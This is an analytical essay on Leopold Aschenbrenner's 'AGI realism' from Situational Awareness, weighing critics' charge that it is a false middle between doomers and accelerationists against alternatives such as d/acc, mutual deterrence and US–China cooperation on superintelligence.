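# Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism" and the charge that it is a false middle

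## What AGI realism claims

AGI realism is a position in the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people across most fields. Leopold Aschenbrenner named it in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and gave it three tenets: superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the most able humans, is a matter of national security; America must lead in building it; and "we need to not screw it up". He offered AGI realism as a third way between people who expect catastrophe from AI and people who want AI to progress as fast as possible. Critics call it a false middle, a position that gets undeserved credit for sitting between two extremes.

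Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He then founded an AI investment firm, also called Situational Awareness. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that the firm managed more than $10 billion in November 2026, four months after a cash crisis forced it to sell most of its public holdings.

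The essay series came out in June 2024 and runs to about 165 pages. In the opening forecast, Aschenbrenner extended the growth in computing power used to train AI and in the efficiency of its algorithms, each about threefold a year, added the gains from turning chatbots into agents, and found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Later chapters cover the build-out of data centres, the security of the AI companies, the control of superhuman systems, the contest with China and the role of the American government. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, credited him with outsize influence from Silicon Valley to Washington. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, pointed out that he invests in AI and so is not a disinterested party. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rests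 on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The three tenets depend on superintelligence arriving at some point, and arriving quickly once it is near, but not on the 2027 date.

### The passage

The name "AGI realism" appears in the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, in a passage of a few hundred words. Aschenbrenner first dismisses those who think that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is about to stall, or that AI is just another tech boom. So his three-way division covers only people who already expect AGI. He finds "two fundamentally unserious rallying cries" among them.

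At one end, Aschenbrenner puts the "doomers", by which he means people who expect catastrophe from AI and call for a pause. He credits them with worrying about AGI years before most others did. But he argues that their thinking has become rigid and lost touch with how deep learning behaves in practice, that their proposals are unworkable, and that they have no answer to the threat from authoritarian states. His examples are claims of a 99% chance of doom and calls to pause AI indefinitely, though he names nobody who makes either.

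He is closer to this camp than his tone suggests. In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* he says that he is not a doomer, and adds in a note that he argued strongly against an AI pause. But he also argues in that chapter that the standard way of making AI behave, in which people rate a system's outputs and training reinforces the ones they approve of, will break down once people can no longer judge the outputs. He writes that failure at that point could easily be catastrophic. He disagrees with the doomers about whether the problem is solvable (he thinks it is, with millions of automated researchers to help), whether to pause, and which danger is the largest. He worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and lasting authoritarian rule than about AI that slips out of control.

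The e/accs, at the other end, are followers of "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants AI progress to go as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner agrees with them that AI progress must continue, but otherwise he mostly accuses them of bad faith. He calls them dilettantes who want to run "wrapper startups" (firms that sell a thin product on top of someone else's model), and says they praise American freedom while taking dictators' money. His one real argument against them is that anyone who denies that AI carries serious risks must be picturing something far weaker than AGI, at most a better chatbot, which makes the e/accs the true "stagnationists".

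Aschenbrenner credits the doomers with having noticed something early, but he agrees with the e/accs on policy. Like them, he concludes that the work must go on, and AGI realism keeps that conclusion.

Aschenbrenner then claims that "the smartest people in the space have converged on a different perspective", but he names none of them and offers no survey. The introduction to the series thanks a number of well-known researchers for discussions, which doesn't show that they agree with him. A little later in the last chapter he makes the weaker claim that San Francisco's AI builders hold "a fairly wide spectrum" of opinion, and that many of them take seriously the possibility that events will go as he describes. They could do so without agreeing on a political programme. The appeal to the smartest people is therefore very weak evidence for the tenets, and the case has to rest on the arguments.

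The tenets themselves carry more than their short titles let on.

- *Superintelligence is a matter of national security.* Aschenbrenner calls it the most powerful weapon mankind will ever have built, and he wants governments to handle it as one. Political scientists have a word, securitisation, for the process in which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures.
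- *America must lead.* This rules out a pause. It also requires much more electricity generation for data centres on American soil, far stricter security at the AI companies, and American control of the core infrastructure in place of deals with Middle Eastern rulers. In a parenthesis he adds that American leadership is the only realistic path to *safe* AGI too.
- *We need to not screw it up.* People may use the new weapons to destroy one another, or the AI may escape control. He calls these dangers "manageable", though not by improvising.

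In the passage, Aschenbrenner demands care but proposes no policy to achieve it, calling only for good people and seriousness. He does propose some policies in the Superalignment chapter, such as cutting data centres off from the internet, using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and, if necessary, devoting a large share of computing power to safety research at the critical moment.

### The argument for the tenets

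The case begins with the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI systems do AI research themselves. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the computer chips available soon after AGI could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. These automated researchers might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, which would produce AI far beyond human level. The obstacle he takes most seriously is that experiments need computing power, which would not grow in step with the number of researchers. He answers that a million-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress tenfold if it made experiments just ten times more productive.

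If superintelligence is then applied to military technology, he expects a century of advances in less than a decade. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on the contest with China, he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how decisive such a lead would be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had time to dig in. Attackers normally need three or five times the defenders' numbers to overcome such a position. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to 20 or 30 years of technology: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 he gave the kill ratio as 100 to 1, which is close to the ratio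 of tank losses.

Aschenbrenner's comparison between Iraq and AI depends on the assumed rate of progress. If superintelligence fits a century of progress into less than a decade, each year brings more than ten years of progress. A lead of two or three years would then amount to at least 20 or 30, about the coalition's lead over Iraq. But if superintelligence sped up weapons research only threefold, a two-year lead would amount to six years, and armies have survived larger gaps.

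Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's advantage was already in the field, whereas a lead in AI has to be turned into hardware first. Aschenbrenner replies that even a nuclear deterrent might fail, because better sensors could find missile submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. On the delay, he replies that superhuman hacking needs no factories, and that a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. These are conjectures about technology that nobody has built, and he acknowledges that we don't know the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. But the argument does not need all of them to come true, and a defence ministry that thought any of them likely would find it hard not to worry about coming second.

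These claims would matter much less if America had no serious rival. Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that Chinese models were no better than those of second-tier American companies, but he argued that China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China seemed able to make chips at the level of Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance. This would raise the total cost of a data centre by much less, because manufacturing the chips is a small part of it. He thinks China has the advantage in electricity. The largest training cluster he foresees would draw 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

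Aschenbrenner argues that China could close the rest of the gap through theft. The security chapter of *Situational Awareness* estimates that America's algorithmic secrets are worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power, and says that thousands of people had access to them with almost no vetting. Some doubt that stolen algorithms would be useful without the tacit skill of the people who developed them. Aschenbrenner replies that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, and that the missing ideas could be explained in an hour's phone call. He considers the theft of a finished model that can do AI research a worse danger, because the thief could start an intelligence explosion at once and America's lead would vanish. He concedes that Beijing may prove incompetent or may overregulate its own industry, but he would not count on it. By his own account,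 then, America was already losing the lead he prizes.

Aschenbrenner argues that it matters so much who wins because superintelligence could let a dictatorship last forever. Every past dictator depended on people, including soldiers who might refuse to fire, officers who might stage a coup, and successors who might have doubts, as Gorbachev did. Robotic soldiers and police built to obey one man would remove that dependence, and AI surveillance with reliable lie detection would find dissenters before they could organise. Aschenbrenner says that he does not know what the right values are, and that this is the reason to keep a world in which people can still discover and correct their mistakes. His argument therefore does not depend on American values being superior. He also does not claim to know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but the loss would be so large and permanent that a moderate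 chance of it would be enough to support his argument. Aschenbrenner accepts that the argument applies to any ruler. He thinks it quite plausible that the head of a private American company with superintelligence could overthrow the American government.

Aschenbrenner ties American primacy to safety through the idea of a healthy lead, a margin of one or two years over rivals, part of which the leader could use to make its systems safe. Suppose that in the middle of the intelligence explosion the tests look ambiguous and the researchers want six months to investigate. Waiting would take a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind, so that country continues and hopes its systems are safe. Aschenbrenner's model is the American atomic bomb project, which was years ahead of the German one. He dismisses the obvious alternative, a treaty to hold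 back, as "fanciful", because breakout, in which one party secretly or suddenly resumes racing, would be too easy and too tempting. He would have America offer China shared benefits and non-interference only once it was clear that America would win.

This is the strongest part of the case, because it gives people whose main fear is uncontrolled AI a reason to want America ahead. But a lead helps only if the leader chooses to use the extra time for safety, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that no AI company has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for it.

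His remedy is the Project, a government-led American AGI effort that he expects to be under way by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. This need not mean nationalisation, and the companies might relate to the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do. He argues that only a state can keep out another state's spies, and that only a state has a chain of command, backed by courts and a constitution, that is fit to hold such a weapon. A state could also make rival companies slow down together when competition would otherwise push them to race. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members as partners. He presents the Project mainly as a forecast rather than a recommendation, though he also calls it the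 only sane option. He is confident that start-ups would be worse than the government, but not that the government would be competent.

### What "false middle" means

A position is a false middle if it gains credibility from appearing to stand between two extremes when the extremes are badly chosen, other options are left out, or the position does not lie between them. Critics of AGI realism tend not to separate these charges, but each requires different evidence.

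The charge of caricature is that Aschenbrenner misrepresents the doomers and e/accs. Testing it requires comparing his descriptions with what people given those labels have written and proposed. Even if his descriptions are accurate, his division may leave out people who hold the cooperative position, the view that rival states, including China, should jointly limit, halt or share the development of superintelligence. They can agree that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the dangers are grave, but still reject the demand that America lead.

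Whether AGI realism falls midway between the doomers and the e/accs depends on the question. Aschenbrenner wants AI progress to continue and rejects a pause, which puts him with the e/accs on the issue that divides the two camps most sharply. He is closer to the doomers on the dangers. He also calls for a state-run effort to beat China to superintelligence, which neither camp, as he describes them, is asking for.

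Lying between two other views does not make a view right or wrong. If Aschenbrenner described his opponents unfairly, he deserves no credit for seeming moderate beside them, but a two-month lead would still be too short to allow a six-month delay. Nor would a fair description of them show that a treaty with China would fail.

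## Whether the three-way division is fair

### The doomers

Rob Bensinger is the kind of person Aschenbrenner calls a doomer. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, and he responded to the essay series the week it came out.

Bensinger (2024), in *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, agrees with much of Aschenbrenner's essay. He agrees that superintelligence looks 5 or 15 years away rather than 50, although he thinks the argument for this has many gaps. He also agrees that a mistake could kill everyone, and that the AI companies are not serious about the dangers and must guard their secrets far better. He disagrees with Aschenbrenner about whether anyone could control such a system. He considers controllable superintelligence much more speculative than superintelligence itself, and he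 expects that if the field continues as it has, whoever builds superintelligence will kill everyone.

Bensinger therefore wants to "indefinitely globally halt" progress towards it, so Aschenbrenner did not invent the indefinite pause, but he leaves out the conditions Bensinger attaches. The ban would last until people are in a radically different position, with a real scientific understanding of what they are doing. For governments that are not yet convinced, Bensinger suggests first confining the most advanced AI development to a limited number of computing clusters, monitoring them all in the same way, offering every signatory the same terms and exempting no government. Companies could still rent chips there, and states would keep the ability to stop later.

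The 99% figure is less representative. Bensinger's post gives no number, and a commenter on it puts MIRI's estimate at 90%. Mowshowitz (2024), in *The Leopold Model*, does mention people he respects who see less than a 1% chance of making superintelligence safe, even with a large lead and ample resources. But Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10% on average. Someone who put the risk at 30% could also reasonably want a pause, and Aschenbrenner's choice of 99% makes the proposal seem to require near-certainty.

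Aschenbrenner has a better case when he complains that doomers ignore the authoritarian threat. The proposal in Bensinger's post would bind dictatorships and democracies alike, but the post does not discuss what a dictatorship could do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. Bensinger would presumably answer that a superintelligence would obey nobody, which is a good answer only if he is right about whether it can be controlled.

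Aschenbrenner also calls the doomers' proposals unworkable, and Bensinger, in the discussion under his post, says the same of Aschenbrenner's plan. He argues that it needs unknown breakthroughs in a slow-moving field within a few years, followed by nearly perfect conduct from a huge bureaucracy, which he compares to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. A halt, he says, requires governments to ban something, which they do all the time. This comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of a halt. A commenter pointed out that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a ban, so even a brief loss of political will could end in catastrophe.

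Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is harder to classify. He agrees with Aschenbrenner almost entirely about security at the AI companies and mostly about electricity. He also gives a 90% chance that a lead of a few months in superintelligence would be decisive in a war. In a companion review, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he accepts the technological forecast for the sake of argument to focus on its consequences. When he showed Aschenbrenner a draft of *The Leopold Model*, he found their views much closer than he had thought.

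Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Aschenbrenner believes it is an ordinary engineering problem, and Mowshowitz gives that only a 20% chance of being true. Mowshowitz puts the chance of solving alignment at perhaps 40% with several spare years and 10% with little time, though he warns that he holds these numbers loosely. If they are roughly right, Aschenbrenner is correct that a healthy lead matters a great deal, since it would quadruple the chance of success, but failure would still be more likely.

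Mowshowitz would like nobody to build superintelligence until people are ready, and he opposes pushing America to go faster. But he concedes that there may be no practical way to stop. He writes that if Aschenbrenner and Bensinger are each right that the other's plan cannot work, "we probably all die". He shares the doomers' fears but not their confidence that development can be halted, so he fits none of Aschenbrenner's three groups.

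### The e/accs

Aschenbrenner is harsher about the e/accs and engages with them less. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes an argument he doesn't mention, that people will learn how to handle AI only by building it. The article also explains that e/acc caught on among technologists who do not work on AI because they feared that public worry about the technology industry would stifle technology in general.

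The sneer about "wrapper startups" does not fit Guillaume Verdon, the movement's best-known figure. He founded Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he debates whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and discusses the risks of concentrated power. He would have little reason to worry about who controls AI if he thought it would never be more than a chatbot.

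Still, others share Aschenbrenner's view that some accelerationists play down the dangers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a "hands-off" camp that treats AI like any other computer application. Its members would sell AI chips to whoever can pay, including America's adversaries, and keep releasing powerful models openly. They defend this by arguing that export controls concentrate power and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues report both arguments and reject them, whereas Aschenbrenner calls the e/accs "a sham".

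### A circle and an appeal to status

Aschenbrenner rejects a pause twice in the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He first says that calls for an indefinite pause are "clearly not the way", which is part of his reason for wanting a third position, AGI realism. One of its tenets is that America must lead, and from this he concludes that "we can't simply 'pause'". Critics object that this is circular, because his case for AGI realism already assumes that a pause is wrong.

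His defenders can reply that the earlier chapters argue for American leadership on two separate grounds: the danger of a rival's victory and the time a healthy lead gives for safety work. Neither depends on the doomers being foolish. But according to the summary Mowshowitz wrote after an exchange with Aschenbrenner, the argument also needs the premise that somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens.

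The reply works, then, but it depends on that premise, which people who want a pause deny. Mowshowitz accepts it only over a longer period and thinks governments could plausibly slow things down. Aschenbrenner supports the premise by arguing in an earlier chapter that a treaty would not hold. Without that claim, the closing passage gives no reason to reject a pause.

His statement that "the smartest people in the space have converged" drew a different complaint. *Questionable Narratives of "Situational Awareness"* objects that he divides the world into a few hundred people who understand and a sleeping mass who do not, so that anyone who disagrees merely lacks awareness. One reader answered that this does not address the substance of his case. On another forum thread, a critic listed the essays' hints about an elite circle, early bets on chip companies and the glamour of working on the Project.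 Someone replied that these are empirical claims and fine to make if true. The critic responded that a hypothetical trading firm, asked whether its accounts are in order, could truthfully say that it employs 20 insanely smart engineers even if the accounts were a mess.

As an empirical claim, the convergence does badly. Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who take AGI seriously, and several of them reject the race:

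- Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, thinks a reckless race between America and China is far less inevitable than the essays suggest.
- Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, praises much of the analysis but calls racing China one of the worst things anyone could try to do.
- The journalist Kelsey Piper wants AI companies with a strong safety culture and hard diplomatic work to avoid a second Cold War.

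Mowshowitz did not take a representative sample, so these reactions cannot show how common such views were. A commenter under Bensinger's post cites a survey in which most alignment researchers favoured pausing or slowing AI progress. Alignment researchers are more worried than most people in the field, but a claim about the smartest people in the field can't reasonably exclude all of them. Mowshowitz suggests that Aschenbrenner may be reporting the consensus inside the leading AI companies. If so, that consensus is about how soon AGI will arrive, and people who agree on that can still disagree about what governments should do.

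### The middle of what?

The table gives each group's typical answers to four questions. The doomers' answers follow Bensinger, and those for the cooperative position follow *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation and deterrence instead of a race. But people who hold the cooperative position differ a good deal about the size of the risk.

| | How great is the risk of losing control? | Should development continue? | Who should control it? | Should an agreement bind rivals? |
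|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Very high; catastrophe is the default | No, not until the science is far better | Nobody yet; states monitor the computing clusters | Yes, all of them |
| E/accs | Low, or no reason to slow down | Yes, as fast as possible | Many private developers | No |
| AGI realists | Serious but manageable | Yes, with perhaps some months' delay for safety near the end | The American government, with companies and allies | Only once America is clearly winning |
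| Cooperative position | Moderate to very high | Only within joint limits, or not at all | States together, or nobody | Yes, including America and China |

On the first question, AGI realism lies between the other two camps. Aschenbrenner expects real trouble controlling AI, which the e/accs play down, but he thinks people can overcome it, which Bensinger denies.

On the second question, Aschenbrenner is close to the e/accs, although he would allow a delay near the end. People who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up would both describe his plan as going ahead.

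The three camps do not fall into a simple order on the third question. AGI realism would concentrate power more than either of the other camps would, and concentrated power is the e/accs' main fear. Its single national project might look like a compromise only if one counted owners, since the e/accs want many and the doomers want none for now. Hendrycks and colleagues rank AI policies by how much control they involve, and they put an "AI Manhattan Project" at the high-control end, along with nationalisation and a pause. Even without formal nationalisation, the Project would give one state the most powerful technology in the world.

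Aschenbrenner would offer China an agreement after the race was decided, whereas doomers want an agreement to prevent the race. While an agreement could still prevent it, his position on agreements is the same as the e/accs'.

The last row of the table also shows how much the division leaves out. Bensinger belongs in that row as well as the first, because he proposes an international ban. Ngo and Piper want to avoid a race without saying that catastrophe is the likely outcome, and Aschenbrenner's objections to "99% odds of doom" do not apply to them.

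### Other third ways

About six months before *Situational Awareness*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a different third way. His essay *My techno-optimism* describes three pictures of a person on a road. In the anti-technology picture, safety lies behind and dystopia ahead. In the accelerationist picture, danger lies behind and utopia ahead. In Buterin's own, danger lies behind and several paths lead forward, some good and some bad. He calls his position "d/acc", where the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised or differential. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) credits Buterin with combining ideas that people often think are in tension.

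Buterin fears much the same things as Aschenbrenner. He thinks a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, and he worries that AI could let a political elite of 500 control a country forever. But he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about government. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that both sides have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, summarises his alternative as building technologies that protect people from catastrophe instead of entrusting AI to governments.

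He also asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. A large majority chose delay, whichever monopolist he proposed. His followers are not a cross-section of the public, but the question is close to the choice between the Project and a pause, and most of them like technology.

D/acc has a serious weakness in dealing with superintelligence. Buterin's examples of successful defence, such as cleaner air and the recovering ozone layer, came after people had lived with the damage for years. A superintelligence that escaped control might allow no second attempt. Jaupi reports in *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* that by January 2025 Buterin was willing to go further, proposing a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), Buterin still seeks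 a path between unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control. His middle way therefore has room for a pause, which Aschenbrenner's rules out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the contrast sharper because it starts from Aschenbrenner's first tenet. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". They distinguish themselves from "doomers", who think calamity is certain, and "ostriches", who hope that events will sort themselves out. They reject three policies: the hands-off approach, a voluntary moratorium, and a government project to win a monopoly on superintelligence. The last is close to what Aschenbrenner wants. They argue that satellites could detect such a project and that China would not sit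 idle while America either gained complete dominance or lost control of its AI.

They propose to deter everyone from trying. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. States would also keep dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthen their own economies and armies. Later, in calmer conditions, they could develop superintelligence slowly under international supervision and share the benefits.

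Hendrycks and colleagues are not entirely fair to their opponents either. The doomers they describe are fatalists, but someone who campaigns for a ban evidently thinks the outcome is still open. They dismiss a moratorium partly because nobody could verify it, but Bensinger's proposal starts with monitored computing clusters. Their own policy, mutual deterrence, also has dangers. *Against racing to AGI* agrees that it could slow both sides down, but doubts that it could halt progress for good and warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage by other means, the only way left to threaten them would be a missile attack.

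## The case for treating superintelligence as a shared threat

People who favor cooperation start from the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner ranks below war and dictatorship. That would threaten everyone, and it would hardly matter which country had built the system. A race makes such an accident more likely because each side cuts corners to stay ahead. America and China therefore share an interest in holding back, even if they don't trust each other. Supporters of this view disagree about what holding back should involve.

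### What they propose

Some, like Bensinger, want a moratorium with no end date. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, prefers a long delay. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out what its researchers call Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think anyone can prevent superintelligence for good, but do think governments can slow it enough for the world to prepare. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. America and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI, so that each could take its time over safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

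Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, gives his reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He lists five problems with racing, including mass job losses, a third world war and AI that nobody can control. A government that doubted AI would become uncontrollable could still want the deal because of the other problems.

Others propose that states build superintelligence together in a single international project and stop anyone else from building it. MAGIC, a proposal for a multinational AGI consortium, is an example. Without rivals, the states would have no reason to hurry, but America and China would have to share the technology that each most fears the other having.

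The research organisation Forethought has proposed a project run by a coalition of democracies. Because it excludes China, the proposal is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to the rest of the cooperative position. In *Situational Awareness* he compares his own coalition to the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner hopes that allies would contribute talent and chips and also check America's use of superintelligence. His later offer to other countries, including dictatorships, resembles the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in that they would share the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. China could accept or refuse these terms but would not help write them.

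The most modest proposal is to keep working with China while restricting what it can buy. Its supporters accept export controls on advanced chips, and some want America to stay economically competitive in AI. They also want joint safety research, reliable communication in a crisis, and explicit promises to avoid particular kinds of escalation. America did something similar during the Cold War, when it withheld military technology from the Soviet Union but still cooperated with it on a 1975 mission in which their crews met in orbit. This kind of engagement would not stop a race, but it might make war less likely.

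### A threat to the nation or to everyone

Six weeks after the essay series came out, Gideon Futerman (2024) argued in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the way people describe a threat affects which of these policies remain possible. He relies on securitisation theory, according to which people treat a danger as a matter of security only if someone with authority presents it that way and the audience agrees, however large it is. For example, if pollution from a country's coal plant near the border killed ten of its neighbour's citizens every year, nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would seem a plausible response.

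Anyone who presents superintelligence as a threat also has to say whom it threatens. When it is framed as a threat to the nation, people usually turn to military force, deterrence and supremacy, but when it is framed as a threat to humanity, they are more likely to consider mutual restraint and limits on what states may do. Futerman thinks these framings compete because each puts a different group's survival first.

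His evidence comes from Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 and died in a fire in Montreal five months later (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023). According to the abstract in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, Sears wanted to know why states keep failing to protect humanity from dangers people have created. He examined attempts to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He concluded that the outcome depends on the great powers, which can take extraordinary measures together if they agree that a danger threatens everyone, but put their own power first if they fear one another more than the danger.

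Futerman lists ten cases from Sears's work and counts four as at least partial successes, so the national framing does not always win. The four are the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. The other six include global warming and the loss of biodiversity.

The implications of these cases for AI are less clear. One reader objected that AI is too unusual a technology for such abstract comparisons. Futerman replied that history is a limited but useful guide, and that Aschenbrenner relies on historical analogies too. Still, the reader has a point, because saving the ozone layer didn't require any great power to give up a military advantage, and giving up superintelligence might. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel, and the attempt to put it under international control failed.

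Sears's definition of failure causes another difficulty. In his terms, an attempt to present something as a threat to humanity fails if states do not then do enough about the danger, so failure leaves the danger in place by definition. When a commenter raised this, Futerman admitted that he had worded the point poorly, and said he could imagine states acting effectively even after the shared framing had lost. He needs to show that the national framing *causes* states to neglect the danger.

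Sears's own theory makes this harder to show. He argued that which framing prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of interested groups inside each country, and leaders' beliefs about the threat. An essay can change beliefs, and it may strengthen one group against another. But if an unstable balance of power matters most, then rivalry produces both the national framing and the neglect, and describing the threat differently would achieve little. Charlie Harrison, commenting on Futerman's essay, also suspected that military and economic incentives could matter at least as much as rhetoric.

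Futerman has an easier time showing which framing Aschenbrenner prefers. He found 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay series and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one refers unambiguously to the risk that AGI poses to humanity. Such counts can show emphasis, but they depend on the words searched for. A search for "humanity" misses "mankind", which Aschenbrenner uses three times in the last chapter of *Situational Awareness* alone.

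The counts are also weak evidence of his aims. Stephen Clare, another commenter, pointed out that Aschenbrenner wants American leadership as a way to safeguard humanity's future. Futerman had already accepted that Aschenbrenner probably believes he is protecting the whole world, but thought the policy would have the same effects whatever its motive.

### Whether the warning helps to start the race

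Futerman accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to bring about the race he predicts. Futerman argues that governments would spend trillions of dollars on something like the Project only if they thought national survival depended on it. If nobody persuades them of that, he argues, superintelligence may take much longer to arrive, and states would give up fairly little by pausing, since they would only be declining a huge expense they might never have wanted. This argument works only if private money would run out before companies built superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects AI to earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year before the government steps in, and that revenue could take them a long way without state funding.

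Aschenbrenner replies that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He thinks the government will take charge of superintelligence whether or not he or anyone else recommends it, and he compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020 almost nobody in power took the virus seriously, but within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects something similar to make Washington take AI seriously, perhaps a demonstration that it can help novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading AI companies.

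But he also argues that, if the Project is inevitable, it should start early, to leave time for tightening security and building a working organisation. Making that argument is pointless unless it could affect the date. His account of the atomic bomb also suggests that warnings matter. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. The letter led to a committee, but Enrico Fermi, whose research was central to the effort, got only $6,000. America did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner credits their report with finally spurring the Manhattan Project into action.

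Events have not yet settled the matter. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that by May 2026 the leading AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, and America had loosened its export controls. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 had not passed, but neither two years of rapid AI progress nor two years of his essays circulating had produced the Project.

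The political commentator Richard Hanania worries more about the effect on China. In his review of the essay series, he agreed that AI companies need better security but doubted that China would make superintelligence a priority without a cue from America. He draws on a distinction in political science between officials who follow a "logic of consequences", working out what would best serve their goals, and those who follow a "logic of appropriateness", looking at what people in similar positions are doing.

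Hanania thinks Chinese officials mostly do the latter, and his main example is biotechnology. China is more restrictive than America in this field, although some Western supporters of genetic enhancement predicted that it would rush to breed cleverer children because it lacked the West's religious scruples. When He Jiankui created the first gene-edited baby, Western ethicists were outraged, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

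The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Aschenbrenner whether his essays might alert China. Aschenbrenner called this a tough trade-off and said he hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read them. Hanania replies that Chinese leaders don't need to read the essays, because if American officials come to think of AI mainly as a national security matter, Chinese officials will pick up the idea from them.

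His argument is weaker if China was already paying attention. The Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it already considered AI important before Aschenbrenner wrote about it. But wanting a strong AI industry is different from racing to build a decisive weapon, and China could still have got the idea of such a race from America.

Hanania only partly supports the cooperative position. He is more optimistic than most people about reaching an agreement with China to slow down, if America decided that was best. This fits his theory, because officials who copy American fears might also copy American restraint. But if superintelligence is close and the problem of controlling it can be solved in time, he thinks there is a case for saying nothing about national security and hoping that China stays distracted.

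### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Futerman doubts that America would ever use a healthy lead to work on safety. During the Cold War, Americans worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, yet it carried on after the German effort had failed. Supporters of Aschenbrenner's proposed government AGI project must first convince the government that national survival depends on winning, then convince the same government that it can safely wait.

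Officials also cannot always rely on experts to correct them. Aschenbrenner likens his circle to the physicists Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Futerman points out that Teller later helped spread false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debates over "Star Wars", the American missile defence programme.

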